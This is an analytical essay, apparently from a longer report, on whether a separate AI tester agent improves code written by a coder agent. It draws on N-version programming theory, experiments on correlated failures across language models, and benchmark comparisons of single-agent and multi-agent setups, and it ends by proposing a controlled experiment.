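With illustrative values of w = 0.2, c = 0.3 and m = 0.1, a wrong candidate gets a PASS 37% of the time, and 7.4% of all candidates are both wrong and passed. Even if the tests caught every fault that the tester doesn't share, 6% of all candidates would still be wrong and passed.

| Share of mistakes the tester shares | Wrong and passed, m = 0.1 | Wrong and passed, m = 0 |
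|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| c = 0.15 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| c = 0 | 2.0% | 0% |

With these figures, halving the shared errors helps more than making the tests catch every other error. Writing more tests from the same interpretation of the specification lowers only m.

In the first case, shared errors make up 6 of the 7.4 points, or 81% of the missed faults. This proportion rises as the tester gets better at catching other faults. Hamdi and colleagues found shared assumptions in 28.5% of their failed submissions. That figure is comparable to the 81%, not to c, because those faults had already escaped the agents' own checks.

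The value of c can't be determined from detection rates either. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, tests written without the code missed about 75% of the faults. That could mean c = 0.75 and the tests catch every other fault, or c = 0 and the tests miss three quarters of the faults for other reasons. To measure c, researchers would need to take inputs on which a program is wrong and count how often a separate tester expects the same wrong output.

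### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers faced a similar question long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Early estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version fails on input x. If two of these programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

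P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. If failures were independent, only the first term would be present. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose programmers work without copying each other, but half of them get the same 1% of inputs wrong, and nobody fails on any other input. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs on average. Instead, they both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

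Eckhardt and Lee call versions independent if the programmers are chosen independently, and stress that this doesn't make their failures independent. The same applies to separate conversations with one model. Each response is sampled independently, and θ(x) is the share of responses that get input x wrong. If that share is high for century years, a coder and a tester in separate conversations are both likely to get them wrong.

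The effect on reliability can be large. In one of their hypothetical cases, each program fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a majority vote that fails on fewer than one input in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed when some inputs are harder than others. On any input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the majority less reliable. CodeT had this problem when most of its programs shared a misreading.

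### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence followed in 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the same tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted program.

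The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so such inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Another common fault was to check whether three points lie on a line by looking for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

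Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after problems in an earlier experiment, and did not think ambiguity had caused any of the common faults. Clear wording therefore can't prevent all shared errors. When the researchers asked the students which parts had been hardest, they gave very similar answers.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment, objecting that its student programmers had followed no disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

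In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own short specification. Independence had also been tested and rejected in a NASA experiment with 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's.

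In Knight and Leveson's data, voting reduced failures from about 700 inputs per million for a single program to about 40 for a majority of three. But they concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of such a system by assuming that its programs fail independently. Their critics never published a test that contradicted this, so Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument.

The reply also cites an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson find this unsurprising, since the people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers. In 1986, they had warned against a proposal to test safety software by running two versions and treating their agreement as proof that the output was correct. A coder–tester loop relies on the same kind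 of agreement when it returns a PASS.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models in place of the students, using the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. The models ran in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

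| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected under independence | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average than the students', but voting helped them less. It cut the average number of failures to about a third, compared with about a seventeenth for the students. Overlapping failures were 3.7 times as many as independence would predict for the agents, compared with ten times for the students. The agents' ratio looks smaller mainly because one very faulty program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly three quarters of the 115 expected overlaps.

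The task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Most of the shared failures occurred because many programs calculated the circle through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, this circle is much larger than necessary, since a circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains the third point. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, and no majority of three failed on more than 419.

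Using different tools did not reliably prevent shared errors. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs written with the same tool. But none of the 11 programs from Codex failed on any input, so some models could evidently implement the geometry correctly. The experiment covers only one specification, which has been public for 40 years, so solutions to it may have been in the models' training data.

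### Agreement between models when both are wrong

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they would share an average of 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure by chance. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of faulty programs for a problem shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. The figure was 71.8% on edge cases, which a tester most needs to get right.

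The researchers also compared the benefit of a majority vote with the benefit it would have if the programs failed independently. Three programs from one model achieved 27% of that benefit, and three from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt made much less difference. The vote achieved 41% when all three programs came from the same prompt and 44% when they came from different prompts, even though one of those prompts asked for an unconventional solution. Telling a model that it is a tester may therefore do little to change its misconceptions, although writing tests is a bigger change of task than writing a program in a different style.

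Faults with the same cause often produced different failures. On one problem about connections in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, even though most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the arrangement of the values.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured whether two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. It used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM and a Hugging Face leaderboard.

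| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random | Effect of having the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | +2.2 points |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | +6.6 points |

The last column comes from a regression that also accounts for the models' accuracy and, for Hugging Face, features such as size and architecture. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but most of the agreement also appeared between models from different developers. Some of it arises because exam questions often include a wrong option that is more tempting than the others.

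Different language models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, forecasting errors can be correlated because an event surprises every forecaster, whereas a program's correct output follows from its specification.

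It isn't clear whether better models share more errors or fewer. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models in their study had the most distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things, since programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026.

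### How far this carries over to coder and tester

None of these experiments paired a coder with a tester, and three differences affect what they can show about c. One is that two agents can fail on the same input but give different wrong outputs. Two wrong answers always match when a function returns True or False, but when it returns an array of numbers, two agents can misread the same sentence and still produce different arrays. The candidate then correctly gets a FAIL, even though the test is wrong too.

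The tester's task also differs from the coder's, so inputs that are hard for one are not always hard for the other. A model that forgets the century rule while writing a function might still remember that 1900 was not a leap year when writing a test. Conversely, a coder only has to write down a long calculation, while the tester may have to carry it out by hand.

A misconception also has no effect on the tests if the tester never tries an input where it matters. The tests still miss the fault, but this miss counts towards m.

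The evidence therefore supports the view that c is well above zero, including for agents from different developers, but doesn't give a figure. The value probably varies a lot between tasks, and should be highest for yes-or-no outputs and common misconceptions, such as the one about the circle through three points.

### A different model as tester

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. With θ_A and θ_B for methods A and B,

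P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It can also be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if half of A's programs fail on 1% of the inputs and half of B's fail on a different 1%, an A program and a B program never fail together.

Language models fall short of this ideal. The least correlated pair in Nogueira and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible benefit in votes of three. In Hamdi and colleagues' protocol, the coder and tester always came from different developers, but the testers still approved wrong programs on the two tasks with the difficult plate formulas. Using a different model is still an easy precaution, and Codex's record on the interceptor program shows that it can sometimes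 remove a shared error completely.

The second model also needs to be good enough. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, no mixed pair was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models. A weak tester would likewise reject good programs from a strong coder, and these false alarms could cancel the gain from fewer shared errors.

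### Known solutions and physical laws

Agents can avoid shared errors more reliably by taking the expected value from a source other than their reading of the specification. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how engineers do this with hardware. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles, so a mistake about one principle needn't affect the instruments that use another.

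A tester can use a trusted library or published results in the same way. Python's standard library has a function that recognises leap years, and a tester that consults it for 1900 gets False even if the model has forgotten the century rule. In scientific computing, Hamdi and colleagues mention three complementary checks:

- An analytical solution is an exact formula for a simple case. An elastic bar of length L and cross-section A, made of a material with stiffness E, stretches by FL/(EA) under a small pulling force F.
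- A convergence study divides the structure into smaller and smaller pieces and checks that the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.
- A physical check tests a law that every correct result must obey, for example that the forces on a structure at rest balance.

These checks work best together because each leaves gaps. Exact formulas exist mainly for simple shapes and loads, so Fable's first program for the stretching material could match one and still be wrong. A convergence study can show that a program steadily approaches an answer, but the program may be solving the wrong problem, which the tester can miss without comparing the answer with an exact solution. Checks against physical laws share the weakness of all general checks, and most of the failed finite element submissions had relied too heavily on general checks.

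Even with a correct formula, the tester can calculate a wrong expected value if it has misread an input. If Kimi K3 had taken its formula from a textbook but inserted the material parameter it had misread, its program and its tests would still have agreed. A published example that includes the numerical result is safer because the tester doesn't have to calculate the expected value.

### Asking the user about ambiguous cases

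The agents can't use a library or physical law to find out whether the user wants 10 to count as "between 1 and 10". Keeping the agents apart doesn't help either, and it can make things worse by preventing questions. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately developed software versions for its 777 aircraft because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements.

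The person who wrote the specification can settle such questions, provided that the system asks the right ones. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system from 2024 called TiCoder for this purpose. Their example is an MBPP task that asks for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The text doesn't make clear whether "aa_bb_cc" qualifies. TiCoder works as follows:

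1. A model writes several programs and several tests from the description.
2. The system runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
3. It asks the user whether the test is right, for example whether "aa_bb_cc" should return True. The user can answer yes or no, or that the input is not valid. In one version, the user can also supply the correct output.
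4. The system discards the programs that contradict the answer and picks another test.

TiCoder scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group of programs by that of the larger, and chooses the test with the highest score. Suppose again that three of five leap-year programs check only divisibility by 4, one has the full rule and one omits the exception for 400. A test for 1900 splits them three to two and scores 2/3, while a test for 2000 splits them four to one and scores 1/4. TiCoder therefore asks the user about 1900 first. The user says that it was not a leap year, which eliminates the three programs that check only divisibility by 4. CodeT and the rule that keeps tests most coders pass would both have favored the majority's wrong answer.

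Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Those who used it were significantly more likely to judge generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. In a larger experiment on MBPP and HumanEval with four models, Pass@1 rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five answers.

In that larger experiment, the hidden reference solution answered each question instead of a person. It simulated an ideal user who always knows the correct output and never misreads a test. Each answer also revealed part of the behaviour that the benchmark would score. The gain shows how much a few correct answers help when a model has already written several different programs. Real users would make mistakes, and some would not know what they wanted until they saw the question. For a task such as simulating a vibrating structure, nobody could confirm the expected output by looking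 at it, though an engineer could still explain what a parameter in the specification means.

TiCoder also depends on disagreement between programs. If all five leap-year programs omit the century rule, the test for 1900 scores zero, so TiCoder doesn't rank it above any other test to ask the user about. A coder–tester protocol can detect even less disagreement, because it usually has only one program and one test suite to compare. It could ask the user whenever a test fails and the specification doesn't clearly support the expected value. To find ambiguities that the coder and tester interpret the same way, it would need more programs or tests, preferably from other models, and it would still miss any ambiguity that all of them interpret the same way.

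## Does the second agent improve the final code?

A tester that shares some of the coder's mistakes is still useful if the final programs are correct more often with it. Hamdi and colleagues measured this on their 17 finite element tasks, running each task five times and scoring the results against a hidden reference implementation. For comparison, each model also wrote programs in a single pass.

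| Configuration | Correct runs out of 85 | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single-pass | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single-pass | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The top-scoring pair, Astra with Fable as tester, cost $65.72 for 85 runs, or about 77 cents each. Astra gained nine correct runs over its single-pass result, while Fable gained only one.

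Fable's Pass³ makes its gain look larger than it was. Fable failed 11 runs across four tasks without a tester and 10 runs across three tasks with Astra as tester. It therefore solved one more task in all five runs, which raised its Pass³. Its Pass@3 fell because it solved the task on the Specht plate element in one run instead of two.

With 17 tasks, the uncertainty is large. Treating the tasks as a random sample and comparing success rates task by task gives these approximate 95% intervals:

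| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Astra with Fable as tester, against Astra single-pass | +10.6 points | +0.9 to +20.3 |
| Fable with Astra as tester, against Fable single-pass | +1.2 points | −5.6 to +7.9 |
| Astra with Fable as tester, against Fable single-pass | +5.9 points | −3.6 to +15.3 |

The last row matters to someone who has both models and would otherwise use only the better one. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the 17 tasks are versions of one problem with different numbers of ready-made helper functions. Eight of Astra's nine extra correct runs came from two such problems, one about a very stretchy material and one about parts that can separate along an interface.

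### What a single agent gains from running its code

The coder–tester runs could execute and revise code while the single-pass runs could not, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. Hamdi and colleagues did not run Astra or Fable as a single agent with the same tools, so the study can't separate the effects of execution, a second agent and a second model on Astra's gain.

They did run six other models as single agents, in SimpleAgent and in OpenHands. The table shows correct runs out of 85.

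| Model | Single-pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 73 | 72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 62 | 45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28 | 56 | 38 |

Every model improved with SimpleAgent, gaining between 2 and 28 correct runs. Kimi K3 gained nine, as many as Astra did with a tester. On the stretching problem without helper functions, Astra with Fable as tester and Claude Opus 5 on its own both went from two correct runs to five. Execution alone could plausibly account for all of Astra's gain.

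The tester looks a little better when judged by the share of failures removed. Astra started with only 15 failures and removed nine (60%), while no single agent in the table removed more than half of its failures. But Fable removed only one of 11. Together the two pairings removed 10 of 26, or 38%, close to the 33% that Opus 5 removed alone in SimpleAgent.

Outside the two tasks that depend on the plate formulas, the coder-tester pairings failed only once in 150 runs. Opus 5 failed seven times in 75 runs with SimpleAgent and four times with OpenHands. On the two plate tasks, Opus 5 in SimpleAgent got five of ten runs right, compared with four for Astra with a tester and one for Fable with a tester. A separate tester may remove occasional slips but do little for mathematics that is hard for both models. But Astra and Fable also made fewer slips than Opus 5 in a single pass, so the comparison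 can't confirm this.

Execution also made some results worse. Each setup covered 102 model-task combinations. SimpleAgent raised the number of correct runs in 41 and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Kimi K3 solved one version of the interface problem in all five single-pass runs, but used up its token budget in all five OpenHands runs without submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct runs to none on a vibration task, although it finished and submitted every time. Luna's Pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6% with SimpleAgent, but the chance to revise did not make the model more consistent, since its Pass³ fell slightly from 38.8% to 38.2%.

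The 85 runs with Opus 5 cost $38.54 in SimpleAgent and $74.15 in OpenHands. The pairing of Astra and Fable cost $65.72, but Fable's tokens cost twice as much as those of Opus 5, and Astra's slightly more. At Fable's prices, the SimpleAgent runs would have cost about $77, so the second agent didn't necessarily make the runs longer. This comparison is rough because the amount of cached input differed.

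### The lower-scoring test writer was in the better pairing

In a separate exercise, all 15 models in the study wrote tests in a single response, without running them. The tests were scored on accepting the reference implementation and rejecting planted faults. Astra scored highest, with 82.6%, and Fable scored 49.9%. Yet the protocol produced more correct programs with Fable as tester than with Astra.

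Most of the difference between the two pairings comes from which model wrote the code. The pairings differed by four correct runs, three of them on the full plate calculation without supplied formulas. Astra solved that task in three of five single-pass runs, and again three times with Fable as tester. Fable never solved it, with or without a tester.

The test-writing scores were also a poor guide to how well the testers did in the loop. On one version of the interface problem, none of Fable's tests in the exercise succeeded, but Astra went from three correct runs to five with Fable as tester. On the plate task that Fable never solved, Astra had scored 65% as a test writer but approved all five of Fable's wrong programs. A tester in the loop can run its tests, notice that an expected value is wrong and correct it, which the exercise didn't allow. It also has to judge the coder's own mistakes,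 which may be harder to detect than the planted ones.

### One agent or several with the same budget

Several agents usually use more tokens than one, and more tokens often improve results by themselves. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts, with the same number of thinking tokens (tokens spent on reasoning before the answer) for each. The single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning.

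They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that one agent derives from C and passes to another. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from, so an agent that makes perfect use of C can always do at least as well as one that sees only M.

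Running a test produces information that wasn't in the context, but a single agent can run tests too. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a single agent uses its context perfectly. *On the risk of coding before testing* found that models write worse tests when a faulty program is in the context, even though they have more information. Tran and Kiela allow for such cases, predicting that several agents can match or outperform a single agent that uses its context badly. It is still unknown whether a coder's own faulty program misleads it when it can also run its tests, and the value of a separate tester depends largely on the answer.

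In agent tasks, the benefit of extra agents seems to depend on how well one agent already does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, in 260 configurations. The six benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Relative to a single agent, performance ranged from an 80.8% gain in financial analysis to a 70.0% loss in planning, depending on the task and the organisation. Extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. By that rule, a second agent would tend to lower the score on the finite element tasks, since both models already succeeded in more than 80% of single-pass runs.

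The rule is only a rough guide, because the regression behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results. The four arrangements also differ from a coder–tester loop, since they mostly divide the work among agents or combine their answers. Still, one finding favours some form of checking, as errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system combined their outputs unchecked, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work first.

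The meaning of "the same budget" is open to dispute. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the 260-configuration study matched average reasoning tokens and maximum iterations but describes no hard limit for each run. The single agent in that study averaged 7.2 turns, while the centrally coordinated team averaged 27.7. In the newer study's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so if a limit covered all tokens, a team would use most of it rereading the same prompts. The newer study therefore sets a strict limit on the tokens agents write and reports the tokens they read separately.

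*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison in software. It describes a system that writes a whole Python library from a requirements document. Several agents plan the library and write the files, and a quality assurance agent runs tests and sends failures back for repair. The researchers tried the system on 104 tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared it with a single agent given about the same amount of computing.

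| System | Median compute per attempt | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | 0.8 node-hours | 33.3% |
| Single agent with matched compute | 29.8 node-hours | 45.8% |
| CodeTeam | 30.0 node-hours | 48.3% |

CodeTeam scores 15 points higher than one model call, but only 2.5 points higher than the matched single agent. Wang and colleagues call the 2.5-point lead modest and report no confidence interval for it. No system passed every test for any task.

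They also switched off the quality assurance agent's testing and repair on 24 of the tasks, which lowered the share of tests passed by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.1). No other agent took over the testing, so the drop shows the value of testing and repair, like the similar ablation of AgentForge. The much smaller gap between the full team and a single agent suggests that it matters less which agent does the testing and repair.

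### Changing the tester while the coder stays the same

*ExecCritic* comes closer to isolating the tester's effect, because it gives the same repair agent tests from different sources. Both roles use a small open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the system resolved.

| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No tests | 61.2% |
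| Untrained | Untrained Qwen | 57.3% |
| Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Trained for repair | No tests | 68.3% |
| Trained for repair | Qwen trained to write tests | 72.6% |

The untrained tester made the final code worse. It wrote a test that failed on the original bug and passed on the known fix for only 22.2% of the tasks. Training raised this to 62.2%, and with the trained repair agent, tests from the trained tester added 4.3 points. The rest of the 11.4-point gain from the first row to the last came from training the repair agent. The configurations with tests also used more compute to write the tests and make up to five revisions, and the paper states that the gain is not compute-matched. The repair agent might have gained something from the extra compute without any tester.

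*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of two writers and two reviewers on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer read the problem and the writer's draft and returned a final program, but could not run any code. The table shows correct programs and the cost per problem.

| Writer | No reviewer | Claude Opus 4.7 as reviewer | GPT-5.5 as reviewer |
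|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 ($0.23) | 106 ($0.39) | 96 ($0.38) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 ($0.19) | 104 ($0.44) | 98 ($0.31) |

GPT-5.5's drafts improved a lot after Claude reviewed them, but GPT-5.5 also got 15 more programs right by reviewing its own work. Most of the gain therefore required only a second look, without tests or a second model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three and broke 13. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the reviewer always had to output a complete program and had no separate step for deciding whether to change the draft. Claude alone solved more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost.

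The table doesn't support mixing models, although the results are sometimes read that way. The two mixed arrangements produced 96 + 104 = 200 correct programs, and the two in which a model reviewed its own drafts produced 106 + 98 = 204. Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer in each total, so differences in ability roughly cancel out. Claude was the better reviewer for either writer, and the experiment shows no additional benefit from using a different model.

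*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives better evidence for mixing models, though it concerns finding errors, not repairing programs. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixture, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. A lightweight model from outside the Claude family did no better than Opus.

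Other kinds of checks have brought smaller gains. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches for 470 SWE-bench Verified tasks without running tests. The review fixed seven patches and broke two, raising the number of correct patches from 380 to 385, a difference that could easily be chance. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a small trained model to choose between alternative actions at selected points in a coding agent's run. The small model intervened at 3.4% of the steps, which raised MiniMax-M2.7's score on the same benchmark from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%. A checker that acts only occasionally may cost less than a tester that judges every candidate.

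### Reports from practice

Developers use one model to check another's code. Song mentions that OpenAI has released a tool for this that works inside AI coding assistants. The release shows that OpenAI expects demand for the tool, but not that the tool improves the final code.

Anthropic is more cautious about extra agents in *Building multi-agent systems*. It reports that its teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. It also reports three kinds of situation in which several agents consistently do better. The warning is more credible because Anthropic sells access to its models by the token and so has no obvious commercial reason to discourage extra agents. But the anecdote is about multi-agent designs in general, and a tester with its own conversation is a much simpler addition than most of them. Measurements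 from real software projects, with and without a separate tester, would be far more informative than either report.

### An experiment that would isolate the tester

Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison of coder–verifier systems with single agents on the same compute budget. With Astra and Fable, such an experiment could have ten configurations. In two, either Astra or Fable works alone, writing, testing and revising its own code. The other eight pair a coder with a tester, varying which model fills each role and whether the tester can read the program.

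The single agent should keep its test suite and follow the same submission rule as the tester. Otherwise, a gain might come from the rule rather than the second agent. All configurations should have the same tools and continue from the same saved first programs, so that a lucky first draft doesn't favour one of them.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Single agent, against the same model in both roles with the code hidden | The effect of a separate tester |
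| Code hidden, against code shown, with the same two models | The effect of hiding the program |
| Mixed pairs, against same-model pairs | The effect of using a different model |

The last comparison has to include all four pairs, because Astra and Fable may differ in ability as coders and as testers. Let S(A, F) be the success rate with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, and so on. The benefit of using different models is then

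½ × [S(A, F) + S(F, A) − S(A, A) − S(F, F)]

If each model adds one fixed amount as a coder and another as a tester, those amounts cancel, leaving only the effect of mixing. This calculation gave 200 against 204 for the reviewers. It becomes less accurate when success rates are close to 100%, so most tasks should be ones a single agent solves only some of the time.

The budget should strictly limit the total number of tokens that all agents in a run write, with tokens read and total cost reported separately. Equal limits don't guarantee equal use, since a run may finish without reaching its limit, as every coder–tester run did in the finite element study. If a single agent finishes early, it could use its remaining tokens for a fresh attempt and choose between the two programs with its own tests. The researchers should also plot success against the number of tokens used.

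A placebo would help separate the effect of the tester's feedback from the effect of being asked to look again. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tests whether coding agents benefit from a message stating their remaining budget by comparing it with an equally routine message that carries no useful information. Here, the placebo could be a fixed request to check the program once more, sent as often as the tester would have sent feedback.

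The sample has to be much larger than 17 tasks. Astra's gain with a tester varied from task to task with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If that spread is typical, about 110 tasks with five runs each would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* was similar in size, running 136 tasks four times in each condition of its main experiment. Ten configurations would take about 5,500 runs and cost a little over $4,000 at 77 cents per run. The tasks would need to be different problems, since several versions of one problem provide less information than the same number of different problems.

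The researchers should save every candidate, test and verdict, and score them all afterwards with the hidden reference implementation. They could then measure the rates of false alarms and missed faults in each round, and how often a correct program became wrong after a FAIL. They could also directly count the errors that the coder and tester share.
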